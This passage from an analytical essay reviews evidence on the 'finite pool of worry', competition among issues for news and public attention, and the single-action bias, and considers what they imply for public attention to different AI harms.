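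Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, who did much to spread the idea of a finite pool of worry, tested attention and worry side by side. They called the weaker idea the finite pool of attention, meaning that when people pay more attention to one threat, they pay less to others. They asked people in the United States, Italy and China how much attention they paid to various threats and how much they worried about them, and tracked the same threats on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Further analysis of a large American sample followed over time gave the same result. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

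An earlier poster on the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from six cities, mostly from between December 2019 and August 2020. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. If worry were a limited resource, it should have been lower. Some people's habit of always giving high scores can't explain this result, because it comes from changes in the same person's answers over time.

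The poster also reports that worry about terrorism rose with the number of COVID-19 cases. Perceived similarity to the pandemic might fully explain the rise in worry about climate change, another global threat that scientists had warned about, but it is a less plausible explanation for terrorism, which has much less in common with a virus. In the published paper, Sisco and colleagues found that perceived connections between COVID-19 and climate change did not fully explain why the two worries went together.

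Even attention fell for only some issues. On Twitter and in the news, according to the poster, more attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment. The obvious reason is that the pandemic was destroying jobs, so articles about one often covered the other. Similarly, a deepfake scandal might draw attention towards AI harms that seem connected to it, such as fraud, and away from those that don't.

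Lower attention could still reduce worry eventually. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder found that directing people's attention to a threat a few times, for a few seconds each, made it seem bigger. If the reverse is also true, a threat that people ignore for years will gradually seem smaller, and surveys from the first months of a crisis would not show this.

### Whether a fearful tweet measures worry

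The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from Twitter. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) compared climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 with daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. When cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets contained less fear and anger. The yearly number of climate tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022).

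The daily comparison is a strength because a slow trend, such as people gradually losing interest in climate change, would not rise and fall with the death toll. Smirnov and Hsieh also point out that the number of climate tweets fell even though Twitter had more daily users in 2020 and 2021 and the United States had bigger wildfires.

The number of tweets measures attention, so its fall fits what Sisco and colleagues found. The dispute is about the emotions expressed in the tweets. If people wrote about the climate with less fear because they felt less fear, the tweets support the finite pool of worry.

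*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Using three word lists that assign words to emotions or score them as positive or negative, it finds that fear, anxiety and other negative emotions declined in climate tweets when COVID-19 surged. The link between surges and these declines was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. This weakening would be expected if fear of the virus caused the declines, because by 2022 many people had been vaccinated and a wave of infections was less frightening.

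However, the average climate tweet can become less fearful without anyone becoming less afraid. Suppose that on a quiet day ordinary users post 60 climate tweets, 30 of them fearful, while news outlets and campaign groups post 40, 4 of them fearful. Altogether, 34% are fearful. Then a wave of COVID-19 arrives. Ordinary users are still as afraid of climate change, but they are busy with the virus and post only 20 climate tweets, 10 of them fearful. The organisations post as before. Now 14 of the 60 tweets, or 23%, are fearful, and a researcher could conclude that users are less worried about climate change when they are only paying less attention to it.

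The subject of the tweets may also have changed. Waves of infection led to lockdowns, which reduced traffic and emissions, and people posted cheerfully about the clean air. These posts count as climate tweets but contain little fear.

A researcher could address the first problem by following the same accounts over time and checking whether each person's climate tweets became less fearful during a wave. Until someone does this, surveys are better evidence about worry, because people who have gone quiet on Twitter can still answer them. The tweets do suggest that people expressed less fear about the climate in public, which may matter to politicians even if private worry stayed the same.

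### Worries that are hard to displace

Evensen and colleagues do not think their results refute the finite pool of worry. They suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool in the decade after the recession. On this view, new threats compete with other worries, but people keep worrying about a threat they have long known.

The suggestion that established worries withstand crises better than new ones would explain why a recession seemed to lower concern about the climate in 2008 and a pandemic did not in 2020. It also makes the finite-pool hypothesis harder to refute, since its defenders can describe any worry that survives a crisis as established. To test the suggestion fairly, researchers would have to say in advance which worries are established and which are new, and then check whether the new ones fall more during a crisis.

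Another, simpler explanation doesn't require a finite pool of worry. People's opinions tend to become more stable as they get to know a subject, as Evensen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who made up their mind about climate change years ago will give the same answer whether the year is good or bad.

Worry about AI may not be as resilient as worry about climate change has been. Most people have had decades to get used to the idea of climate change, but far less time to form a view about losing control of AI. If worries resist displacement only once they are established, other concerns would displace worry about catastrophic AI risk much more easily than worry about the climate.

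### Smog in Nanjing

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that worry about air pollution declined in Nanjing, even though people in Chinese cities had lived with it for years and could see and smell it. This suggests that familiarity does not always keep people worried about a risk. Residents answered questions about how frightening smog was, how badly it would affect their health and whether it could be fatal, 508 of them in 2018 and 2019 and 500 others in 2022. Perceived risk was significantly lower in 2022, and people were more willing to accept pollution at every concentration.

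However, Nanjing's air had become cleaner, so residents had good reason to fear it less. The researchers tried to rule out this explanation by estimating how much pollution each person breathed in, and found that the estimate did not predict how dangerous the person thought smog was. But the estimate depends on body weight, sex and hours spent outdoors as well as on the air itself. A heavy man who works indoors and a thin woman who works outdoors get different estimates, though both can see equally well that the air has improved. The test therefore doesn't show that cleaner air made no difference.

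The surveys also differed in method, with the first done in person and the second online. The authors checked that the questions worked similarly in both and reweighted the samples to match the city's population, but they accept that their design can't show that COVID-19 caused the change in any individual.

Posts on the Chinese platform Weibo give some support to the idea of a finite pool of attention. In 2019 people in Nanjing posted about air pollution roughly 400 to 700 times a quarter and hardly ever about COVID-19. Posts about the virus jumped to more than 400 in the first quarter of 2020, and posts about air pollution declined gradually through 2020 and 2021. The pattern did not fully hold at the end of 2022, when posts about COVID-19 peaked at nearly 1,000 in a quarter but posts about air pollution stayed fairly stable.

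The same study uses the World Risk Poll, which asked people in more than 120 countries to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. The share who named a health risk rose from 14.7% in 2019 to 19.6% in 2021, while the share who named pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. People could name only one risk, so health's share could rise only if other shares fell. But the combined share for all environmental risks fell by only 0.3 percentage points while health's rose by 4.9, so at least nine-tenths of the rise in health came from non-environmental answers. The questionnaire may also explain part of the rise, because it added COVID-19 to its list of health risks in 2021.

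### War in Ukraine

If people have a limit on how much they can worry, worries should compete most in those close to it, and few populations can be closer than one under bombardment. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from September and October 2023, more than a year and a half after the full-scale invasion. Respondents rated the effect of the war on their lives from 0 ("no impact at all") to 10 ("my life changed completely"), and 52% of them answered 10. They also said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

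| Effect of the war on the respondent's life | Share with high worry about climate-related weather |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 44% |
| 6 to 9 | 40% |
| 10 | 56% |

The people whose lives had changed most were the most worried about the weather, the reverse of what a finite pool of worry predicts. After adjustment for age, sex, region and whether they lived in a town, their odds of reporting high rather than low worry were 2.35 times those of the least affected group. But they were only about 1.3 times as likely to be very worried (56% compared with 44%, as the table shows). The middle group did not differ significantly from the least affected.

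Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only a severe crisis has this effect, because it destroys people's basic assumption that the world is safe and makes other disasters easier to imagine. The pattern could also come from how people answer questions. Some respondents tend to choose the end of any scale. They would say that their lives had changed completely and that they were very worried, which would raise worry only in the group that answered 10.

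The survey also took place only once, so nobody knows how worried these people were before the war. Anxious people may have suffered more from the war and worried more about the weather all along. Some of the extra worry may also be reasonable, since a family with a shell hole in the roof has more to fear from a storm than a family whose roof is intact. In that case the war made a particular danger worse rather than spreading a general mood of fear.

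Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with a strong finite pool, since even in the middle of a war, 49% of all respondents reported high worry about climate-related weather. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts, though it describes the overall evidence for the finite pool as mixed.

Experiments outside Ukraine have also had differing results, according to Błaszczyk and Dyczek. Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after one about the climate alone. In a German experiment, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. Survey results from the pandemic also differ. Stefkovics and colleagues found that climate concern rose in several European countries, while Gregersen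 and colleagues found a small fall in Norway.

Of the studies in the table below, only those by Sisco and colleagues and by Błaszczyk and Dyczek clearly asked people how worried they felt. The "worry" results in the others are based on people's beliefs, their priorities or the wording of tweets.

| Study | Measure | Attention result | Worry result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Kotchen | Google searches in US states | Fell when unemployment rose | No data |
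| Scruggs and Benegal | Opinion surveys in the US and Europe | No data | Concern fell, cause uncertain |
| Evensen and colleagues | Seriousness ratings from the same 1,858 UK residents, and UK tweets | Fell by more than half | Seriousness almost unchanged |
| Beiser-McGrath | Priority among the same UK respondents | No data | Priority fell slightly |
| Sisco and colleagues | Survey answers, tweets and news in three countries | Fell | Did not fall |
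| Spisak and colleagues | Links shared on Facebook in the US | Fell by 80% | No data |
| Smirnov and Hsieh | Number and emotional content of climate tweets | Fell | Tweets became less fearful |
| *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* | Perceived risk among different Nanjing residents, and Weibo posts | Fell in 2020 and 2021 | Perceived risk fell, but the air was cleaner |
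| Błaszczyk and Dyczek | Worry among 2,014 Ukrainians, at one time | No data | Higher in those the war affected most |

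## Limited room in the news and on the public agenda

Surveys from the pandemic suggest that people can take on a new worry and still keep the old ones. Editors are more constrained because a front page or an evening bulletin can fit only a limited number of stories. According to Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), an American network newscast in the early 1990s ran for about 22 minutes excluding commercials, long enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the New York Times usually put seven or eight on its front page.

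An editor who adds a story about AI and human extinction therefore has to drop another story. On most days, the dropped story won't be about deepfakes or any other AI topic, because most news isn't about AI.

### Public arenas and their carrying capacity

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) based a theory on this kind of scarcity. They argue that social problems compete for attention in public arenas, such as the news media and legislatures, where people debate public matters. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. Ecologists use the same term for the number of animals a habitat can support.

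To stay on the agenda, a problem also needs lasting drama. Scientists' warnings about global warming, for example, got little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of summer 1988. The arenas also influence each other. A newspaper investigation may lead to a legislative hearing, which gives newspapers more to report, so a problem that gets slightly more attention early on can end up with most of it.

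The need for drama may put some AI harms at a disadvantage, whichever camp is louder. A bank's software that turns down slightly too many applicants from one neighbourhood could lose attention to more dramatic harms, such as a faked video of a president or a machine that escapes human control.

A problem can lose its place at the top of the public agenda without disappearing. *Celebrity status* quotes a summary by Geels and Penna (2015) of Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy of problems. A few problems are celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. If catastrophic AI risk became a celebrity, biased algorithms could drop to the middle of the hierarchy and remain there for years, with a small group of people still committed to the issue.

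Sympathy may be limited too. As Zhu explains, Hilgartner and Bosk think people deal first with problems that affect them directly and have only their "surplus compassion" left for everything else. An illustrator who expects to lose her job to AI may have little compassion left for a stranger arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match. This resembles the finite pool of worry, except that it concerns sympathy rather than fear.

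Some researchers presented competition between issues for attention as an advance on older accounts in which issues pass through stages of growth and decline. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, call the distinction between the two accounts false, because the stages describe how attention changes and competition explains why. But an issue can also lose attention without being displaced by another. Coverage of biased algorithms might shrink because reporters had run out of new cases, and a count of articles would show the same decline as if another issue had displaced it.

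Zhu divides the public agenda into the agendas of interest groups, the media, the audience and individual policymakers, plus the policy agenda, which is best measured by budgets. Each has less capacity than the one before it. Thousands of interest groups can each promote a cause, while a government has only one budget to divide.

Zhu considers the audience's limit the most fundamental one, and new outlets don't remove it. Channels such as CNN broadcast news around the clock, but there was little evidence that they covered more issues, and their viewers still had only 24 hours in a day. Websites and social media have no fixed front page, but they compete for the same limited time.

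### An equation for competing issues

Zhu turned the idea into an equation for how the share of people who care most about an issue changes from one week to the next:

ΔP(t) = b · Σᵢ [M(t−1) × Qᵢ(t−1)] − c · Σᵢ [Nᵢ(t−1) × P(t−1)]

- P is the percentage of people who name the main issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP(t) is the change in P between week t−1 and week t.
- M is the number of news stories about the main issue.
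- Qᵢ is the percentage of people who name a competing issue, i.
- Nᵢ is the number of news stories about that competing issue.
- Σᵢ means adding up the results for all the competing issues.
- b and c are the strengths of the two effects, which the researcher estimates from the data.

The part with b represents recruitment, in which stories about the main issue lead people who used to name another issue to name the main one. The part with c represents defection, in which stories about other issues lead people who used to name the main issue to name one of those instead.

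Suppose 20% of people name the budget deficit and 30% name a war, b and c are both 0.01, and last week there were 10 stories about the deficit and 5 about the war. The deficit gains 0.01 × 10 × 30 = 3 points and loses 0.01 × 5 × 20 = 1 point, so its share rises to 22% and the war's falls to 28%. Another 10 stories about the deficit the following week would shift slightly fewer people to it, because fewer people would still be naming the war. If everyone already named the deficit, more stories about it would have no effect.

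Zhu fitted the equation to three issues between June 1990 and April 1991: the US federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. The news stories came from the front page of the New York Times and the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC. Zhu estimated separately how strongly news about each issue drew people away from each of the others, which gave six estimates. If attention is zero-sum, so that one issue gains only what others lose, all six should be positive.

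| News about | Effect on people who named the deficit | Effect on people who named the war | Effect on people who named the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deficit | – | Drew them away | Added to their number |
| The war | Drew them away | – | Added to their number |
| The recession | Drew them away, but not significantly | Drew them away, but not significantly | – |

The deficit and the war competed as the theory predicts, with about equal strength in each direction (0.53 and 0.47). The war gained public attention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again when the American-led military build-up made fighting imminent, while the deficit gained attention around the government shutdown that October.

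When news about the deficit or the war increased, more people named the recession, which is the opposite of what a zero-sum theory predicts. According to Zhu, this was probably because reporters covering these issues often speculated about the damage to the economy. Later, attention to the economy also rose with attention to COVID-19, probably for a similar reason.

Zhu still considers competition the norm, because four of the six estimates are positive. But two of those four could easily be due to chance, which leaves two clear results that support the theory and two that contradict it.

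Another limitation is that the analysis covers 48 weeks with only 16 polls and fills the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The three issues made up about 40% of the answers, so some people who began naming the deficit may previously have named crime or drugs. Zhu acknowledges that figures for the whole population can't show that individuals switched from one issue to another. The invasion of Kuwait would have alarmed Americans regardless of how many front-page stories the New York Times ran, so the events themselves may explain part of the apparent effect of news coverage.

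Even so, including rival issues is better than looking at one issue at a time. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that single-issue models overstated the effect of news coverage by 30% to 78%. Studies of how AI headlines affect public opinion could also overstate the effect if they ignored whatever else was in the news that month.

### How many issues the agenda holds

A new issue can join the public agenda without replacing an old one if the agenda grows. McCombs and Zhu (1995), in *Capacity, Diversity, and Volatility of the Public Agenda*, looked for such growth in 40 years of answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem, and in about 15,000 individual answers from three of those years. They found no significant linear increase in the agenda's capacity.

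The agenda did become more diverse, meaning people's answers spread more evenly across issues, and more volatile, meaning issues came and went faster. McCombs and Zhu suggest that education was making Americans aware of more issues while the agenda's capacity stayed limited, so each issue held its place for less time. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021) reports that later researchers who updated the work also found greater diversity but little change in volatility.

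Estimates of this capacity are rough. Zhu cites surveys in which people could name as many important issues as they liked, and on average they named no more than four or five. Camargo and colleagues expect five to nine issues to get most of the attention at any time, based on a well-known psychological estimate that people can process about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Neither figure is a limit on worry, since people can easily worry about a problem they don't name.

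Simply counting issues gives a problem that 1% of people name the same weight as one that 50% name. Camargo and colleagues instead calculate an effective number of issues:

Effective number = 2^H, where H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is each issue's share of attention, and the sum covers all the issues. Four issues with 25% each give an effective number of 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the effective number is only about 2.6.

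The result depends on how researchers sort the answers. If an agenda has five categories, one of them AI, and each gets 20% of attention, the effective number is 5. If another researcher splits the AI category into deepfakes, job losses, biased decisions and catastrophic risk, with 5% each, the effective number rises to about 6.6, even though people's answers are the same. So we can't tell from a finding that the agenda holds six issues whether AI would take up one place or four.

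### What pushed the environment out of the news

Research on environmental news suggests which issues get covered when space is short. *The crowding-out effect*, Djerf-Pierre's 2012 study of 30 years of television news, found that news about the economy and wars crowded out environmental issues in times of crisis, according to *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021).

British television fits this pattern. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* describes a comparison of the BBC's and ITV's weekday 10 pm bulletins in 2007 and 2014. It found that the economy got significantly more coverage in 2014 and that environmental issues had almost disappeared. But climate coverage in Britain was unusually high between 2007 and 2009, so some decline was likely even without a financial crisis.

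In Sweden's 1988 election, the parties, the voters and the media all put the environment at the top of their agendas. Public interest and coverage then fell together during the 1990s, and newsrooms cut back heavily on environmental journalism, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Spirals of Attention. Environmental Journalism in the Swedish News Media*. It is hard to say whether the public or the newsrooms lost interest first. Either way, such cuts can outlast the crisis that prompted them, because a newspaper without an environment reporter will miss stories even when it has room for them.

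The most careful estimate comes from Switzerland. *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* analysed about a million articles from 34 news outlets and tweets from nearly 300,000 Swiss users between April 2019 and October 2020. It used a statistical model based on data up to the end of January 2020 to predict how much climate coverage there would have been without the pandemic. There were 46% fewer climate articles than predicted, or about 60 fewer a day, and 55% fewer climate tweets.

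These estimates depend on the accuracy of the prediction. The months before the pandemic included a Swiss national election, large climate demonstrations and two visits by Greta Thunberg, one to New York and one to Davos and Lausanne, for events that drew heavy coverage. Interest might have faded after such a busy period even without the virus. Lockdowns also stopped demonstrations, leaving fewer climate events to report, which would have reduced coverage even in a newspaper with unlimited space.

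Some climate activists tried to win back attention by linking their cause to the pandemic, with hashtags such as #fighteverycrisis. About 11% of climate tweets in 2020 referred to COVID-19, but only 0.5% of tweets about COVID-19 referred to the climate. Linking a smaller issue to a bigger one may therefore not get the attention of people following the bigger one.

### When the question creates the competition

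Many studies of the public agenda rely on surveys that ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used responses to Gallup's version of the question from 1958 to 2020. They concluded that issues on the American agenda essentially compete, and that the balance between competition and cooperation has not changed. Issues involving material values, such as economic security, were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to rise and fall together.

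Some issues gain attention together, even though forcing people to choose between issues makes this pattern less likely to appear. One issue's share can fall even when everyone becomes more worried about it.

For example, in a hypothetical survey, 100 people rate their worry about three AI harms from 0 to 10 and then name the one that worries them most. Forty people rate deepfakes 7, job losses 5 and loss of human control 4. Another 20 rate deepfakes 7, job losses 5 and loss of control 6. The other 40 rate deepfakes 4, job losses 7 and loss of control 3. A month of bad AI news then raises every rating by one point, except that the group of 20 raises its rating for loss of control by three points, from 6 to 9.

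| Harm | Average worry before | Average worry after | Named as top concern before | Named as top concern after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 5.8 | 6.8 | 60% | 40% |
| Job losses | 5.8 | 6.8 | 40% | 40% |
| Loss of control | 4.0 | 5.4 | 0% | 20% |

All 100 people are more worried about deepfakes than before, yet the share who name deepfakes as their top concern has fallen by a third. A newspaper that saw only the last two columns could report that fear of runaway AI had distracted the public from deepfakes. But the 20 people who changed their answer are also more worried about deepfakes than before, and now rate them 8.

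Lists of trending hashtags have the same defect. As FREE Policy Briefs points out, whether hashtags about Russia's war in Ukraine trend depends partly on how interested people are in sport, music, television and cats. A hashtag can drop off the list during a football final even if more people are using it than before.

Ratings and choices gave different results in a survey of AI experts by Saeri and colleagues. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated how severe the harm from various risks would be, from 1 to 5, and chose from a list of 24 risks the three that concerned them most over the next five years. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th by how many experts chose it but 20th by severity.

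Saeri and colleagues tentatively suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be especially salient, or that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. For example, a specialist in cyberattacks might choose overreliance because she sees her colleagues paste a chatbot's answers into their reports every day. She might also care that they are losing their skills, even if this causes no deaths.

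But the rankings also came from different sets of experts. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, while everyone could choose from the whole list. The gap could therefore arise because specialists in overreliance consider it less severe than other people do, rather than because rating differs from choosing. To isolate the effect of the question, the same experts would have to answer both questions about all 24 risks.

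Ranks can also make small differences look large. The five most severe risks had average ratings between 3.44 and 3.49, so a few changed answers could have reordered them. The experts' choices were also widely spread. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random. "Competitive dynamics", the pressure on developers to race each other, shared the highest severity rating but wasn't among the five most chosen risks.

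### One slot or several

Whether AI harms compete with each other in the news depends on how editors group them. A newspaper with a single AI reporter has roughly one slot for the subject, so if she spends a week on extinction, she can't spend it on biased hiring software. If the crime reporter covers deepfake fraud and the economics reporter covers layoffs, a story about jobs lost to AI would compete with stories about inflation and interest rates, and more talk of extinction would hardly affect it.

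Legislatures differ in the same way. If one committee handles everything about AI, a hearing on loss of control takes time from a hearing on deepfakes. If the justice committee handles deepfakes and the labour committee handles job losses, both can work at once, at least until their bills need debate time in the full chamber.

Even when related problems share a slot in the news, the slot can grow. On the main news programme of Swedish public television between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one kind of environmental problem went along with more coverage of other kinds. Wars and recessions took space from the environment, but environmental problems generally did not take it from each other. Zhu mentions a similar study of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either reinforced coverage of the others or was unrelated to it. If AI harms follow the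 same pattern, a banking crisis is more likely to reduce coverage of deepfakes than warnings about extinction are.

Coverage of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that sank in 2014, is a counterexample. Attention to the government's responsibility and attention to the ferry's owner displaced each other in online news, in blogs and on Twitter. A plausible reason is that they were rival answers to who was to blame. Some stories about AI could compete in the same way. After a serious accident, coverage that presents the AI as uncontrollable may displace coverage of the company's decision to release it.

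Counts of AI news stories can help show whether coverage of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but only if they distinguish the number of stories from their share. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI risks in one year, 90 on present harms and 10 on catastrophe. The next year it publishes 300, with 240 on present harms and 60 on catastrophe. It now publishes more than two and a half times as many stories about present harms, even though their share has fallen from 90% to 80%.

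The larger number doesn't prove that there was no crowding out either, because without the 60 stories about catastrophe there might have been 270 about present harms. A researcher could check this with the Swiss method, using the months before a burst of extinction headlines to predict how many stories about deepfakes, bias and lost jobs would normally follow, and then counting how many appeared. Fewer stories than predicted would suggest crowding out, and more would suggest priming, provided that no election or wave of layoffs fell in the same weeks.

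## The single-action bias

Campaigners want people to worry about a risk mainly because they hope worry will lead to action. But people who take one step against a risk may stop there, even when further steps would help. Weber called this the single-action bias in her work on Illinois farmers.

The finite pool of worry describes how several risks compete for one person's worry, while the single-action bias concerns several actions against the same risk. Either could exist without the other. If both exist, protecting yourself against one risk should make you worry more about the rest. For example, a man who has just installed a burglar alarm would worry less about burglars and more about his heart.

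### How one action could end the worry

In her 2006 paper, Weber builds her explanation on her claim that people take precautions against things that worry them. When someone notices a danger, they worry and look for something to do about it. Once they have done something, they worry less and have little motive to do more, even if most of the danger remains.

According to Weber, people differ in which action they take, and the one they choose isn't necessarily the most effective. She suggests that the habit of taking only one action served our ancestors well because a single action, such as climbing a tree to escape a lion, was usually enough against the dangers they faced. Modern risks often require several precautions at once.

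Suppose a woman worries that criminals will clone her voice with AI and trick her elderly father into sending them money. She puts the chance at 6% over the next few years and the likely loss at £20,000, an expected loss of £1,200. She and her father agree on a code word, which lowers the chance to 4%. A limit on transfers from his account would lower it to 1%, cutting the expected loss by another £600, and would take only a short phone call to the bank to set up. If she never makes the call because she stopped worrying once they had the code word, she has shown the single-action bias.

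The bias therefore has four parts:

1. A person worries about a risk and takes a step against it.
2. A further step would still reduce the risk by enough to be worth its cost.
3. The person is less likely to take the further step than if they had not taken the earlier one.
4. This happens because the earlier step lowered their worry by more than it lowered the risk.

The last part is Weber's explanation of the other three, and she qualifies it with "presumably". People could well stop too soon for some other reason, so evidence that they stop doesn't show that worry contributes.

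### Other reasons to stop

People often stop after one step because one step is enough. If the code word had lowered the chance of fraud to 0.1%, the transfer limit could save at most £20 on average, and the woman could reasonably decide not to bother. She would also be less worried, but only because her risk was lower.

Someone with a limited budget may stop taking precautions while still very worried. For example, a farmer who has spent all his savings on an irrigation system can't also buy crop insurance, even if he wants it.

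Some measures are substitutes for each other. Grain storage lets a farmer wait for a better price after a poor year, and insurance pays out when the crop fails. Both help keep income steady, so a farmer with one has less need of the other.

In moral licensing, people who have done a good deed feel entitled to lapse afterwards. Someone who cycles to work all week might feel she has earned a flight to Spain. This explanation suits actions that benefit other people, but not the code word or the irrigation system, because few people feel virtuous about protecting their own money.

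*Crowding out*, an article from the New Zealand environmental research institute Manaaki Whenua, distinguishes two models of this kind. In the moral credits model, past support for a cause encourages people to withdraw support later. In the moral credentials model, it makes them complacent or less concerned. The second model is hard to tell apart from Weber's, since both predict that concern will fall.

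The explanations differ most in what happens to worry and in what would get the person to act again.

| Explanation | Worry after the first step | What would prompt a second step |
|---|---|---|
| Single-action bias | Falls by more than the risk does | A reminder of the danger that remains |
| One step is enough | Falls in line with the risk | A rise in the risk |
| Limited budget | Can stay high | More money or time |
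| Substitutes | Falls in line with the risk | Failure of the first measure |
| Moral licensing | Need not change | A feeling of not having done one's share |

### Illinois farmers who did one thing

Weber's original evidence comes from *Perception and expectation of climate change*, which she dates to 1997. According to Weber, Illinois farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s were likely to change how they grew their crops (such as by irrigating), change how they sold them (such as by fixing a price in advance on the futures market), or lobby the government (such as over ethanol taxes). They hardly ever did more than one of these, though a combination might have protected them better.

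Weber's 2006 account gives neither the number of farmers nor how many took no action, one or several. These figures matter because, if each action is rare, most people who act at all will take only one. The table shows what would happen if the three actions were equally common and taking one had no effect on taking another.

| Share of farmers who take each action | Take none | Take exactly one | Take more than one |
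|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 40% | 22% | 43% | 35% |

In the top row, nine-tenths of the farmers who act at all take exactly one action, which an observer could easily mistake for a bias. In the bottom row, about a third of all farmers would take more than one action, so if hardly any did, something must have been stopping them. Weber's statement that concerned farmers were "likely" to act suggests that the real figures were closer to the bottom row, but it is hard to tell without the counts.

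Even if few farmers took a second action, there could be several reasons. Irrigation is expensive, and a farmer may not have time to lobby. Farmers may also have different talents, so one who enjoys following the futures market may leave lobbying to a neighbour who likes meetings. Weber writes that fear of climate change "seemed to" raise a flag that came down after one action, but she cites no measurement of how worried the farmers were after they acted.

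### Radiologists who miss the second lesion

Weber's other example is that radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking and miss others, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Her source, *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991), tested ten observers on chest X-rays. Their accuracy at detecting real abnormalities was significantly lower after an artificial nodule (a small lump) was added to the images.

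However, the observers generally kept looking after they found the added nodule. An inspection typically lasted 46 seconds. On average, observers found the added nodule after 18 seconds and the real abnormality after 25, and they made false reports at around 33. They spent the same total time on images with two abnormalities, one or none. If finding an abnormality had ended the search, they should have spent less time on images that contained one.

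Berbaum and colleagues attribute the effect partly to "strategic halting of search", so decisions about when to stop may play some part. They also attribute it to perceptual capture, which roughly means that one finding draws the observer's attention away from others. An observer whose eye keeps returning to a nodule can miss a fracture while still searching and feeling just as worried.

The effect has since changed. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski found that adding a nodule no longer made readers worse at detecting other abnormalities or changed how long they looked, but it did make them more reluctant to report those abnormalities. This is a little closer to Weber's idea, since one reported finding makes a second report less likely. But the readers may simply have wanted stronger evidence before adding to a report that already contained something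 important.

There are also good reasons to doubt that worry is involved. The danger is to the patient, and a radiologist who has just found a tumour has, if anything, more reason to be concerned about that patient than before. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff of Duke University studied the same kind of error in ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images, according to a summary on the research blog beSpacific. The error depended on how common each type of target was, how many targets people expected, rewards, and time pressure. People looking for shapes on a screen have little to fear, so the error doesn't seem to require worry.

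The influence of expectations suggests that some of these searchers acted sensibly. If nearly all images contain at most one target, it is reasonable to move on after finding one. The radiology research therefore shows that people can miss a second problem after finding the first, but it is poor evidence that people stop their efforts because taking action relieves their worry.

### Grain storage, irrigation and insurance in Argentina

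Hansen and colleagues looked for the single-action bias in the same planning exercise they used to test the finite pool of worry and, "contrary to expectations", did not find it. The 14 Argentine farmers rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision: which crops to plant where, the details of growing maize, how to price the harvest, and other farm management. If one action took away the motive for others, farmers who rated one kind of decision highly should have rated the rest lower. No two ratings were significantly negatively correlated, either before or after the farmers saw the forecast of a dry spring.

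This is weak evidence against the bias. With 14 people, a correlation has to be about −0.53 or stronger to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If participants tended to score everything high, that could also have hidden a trade-off.

Hansen and colleagues suggest another reason for the result. The farmers rated all four kinds of decision at once and only imagined making them, whereas under the theory, worry falls when someone actually does something. That is a fair point, but it means the exercise could not really have tested the theory.

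The farmers also made planting plans. After the forecast, they changed, on average, both the number of maize plots on one of the two farms and when they would sow maize. These averages don't show whether the same farmers made both changes, but they give no sign that the farmers could manage only one adjustment.

Hansen and colleagues did report a single-action bias in what farmers had done on their own farms. Farmers with grain storage were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have taken out crop insurance (−0.47). When Weber presented this research in 2006, she cited both correlations as evidence for the bias but did not mention that the planning exercise had shown no sign of it.

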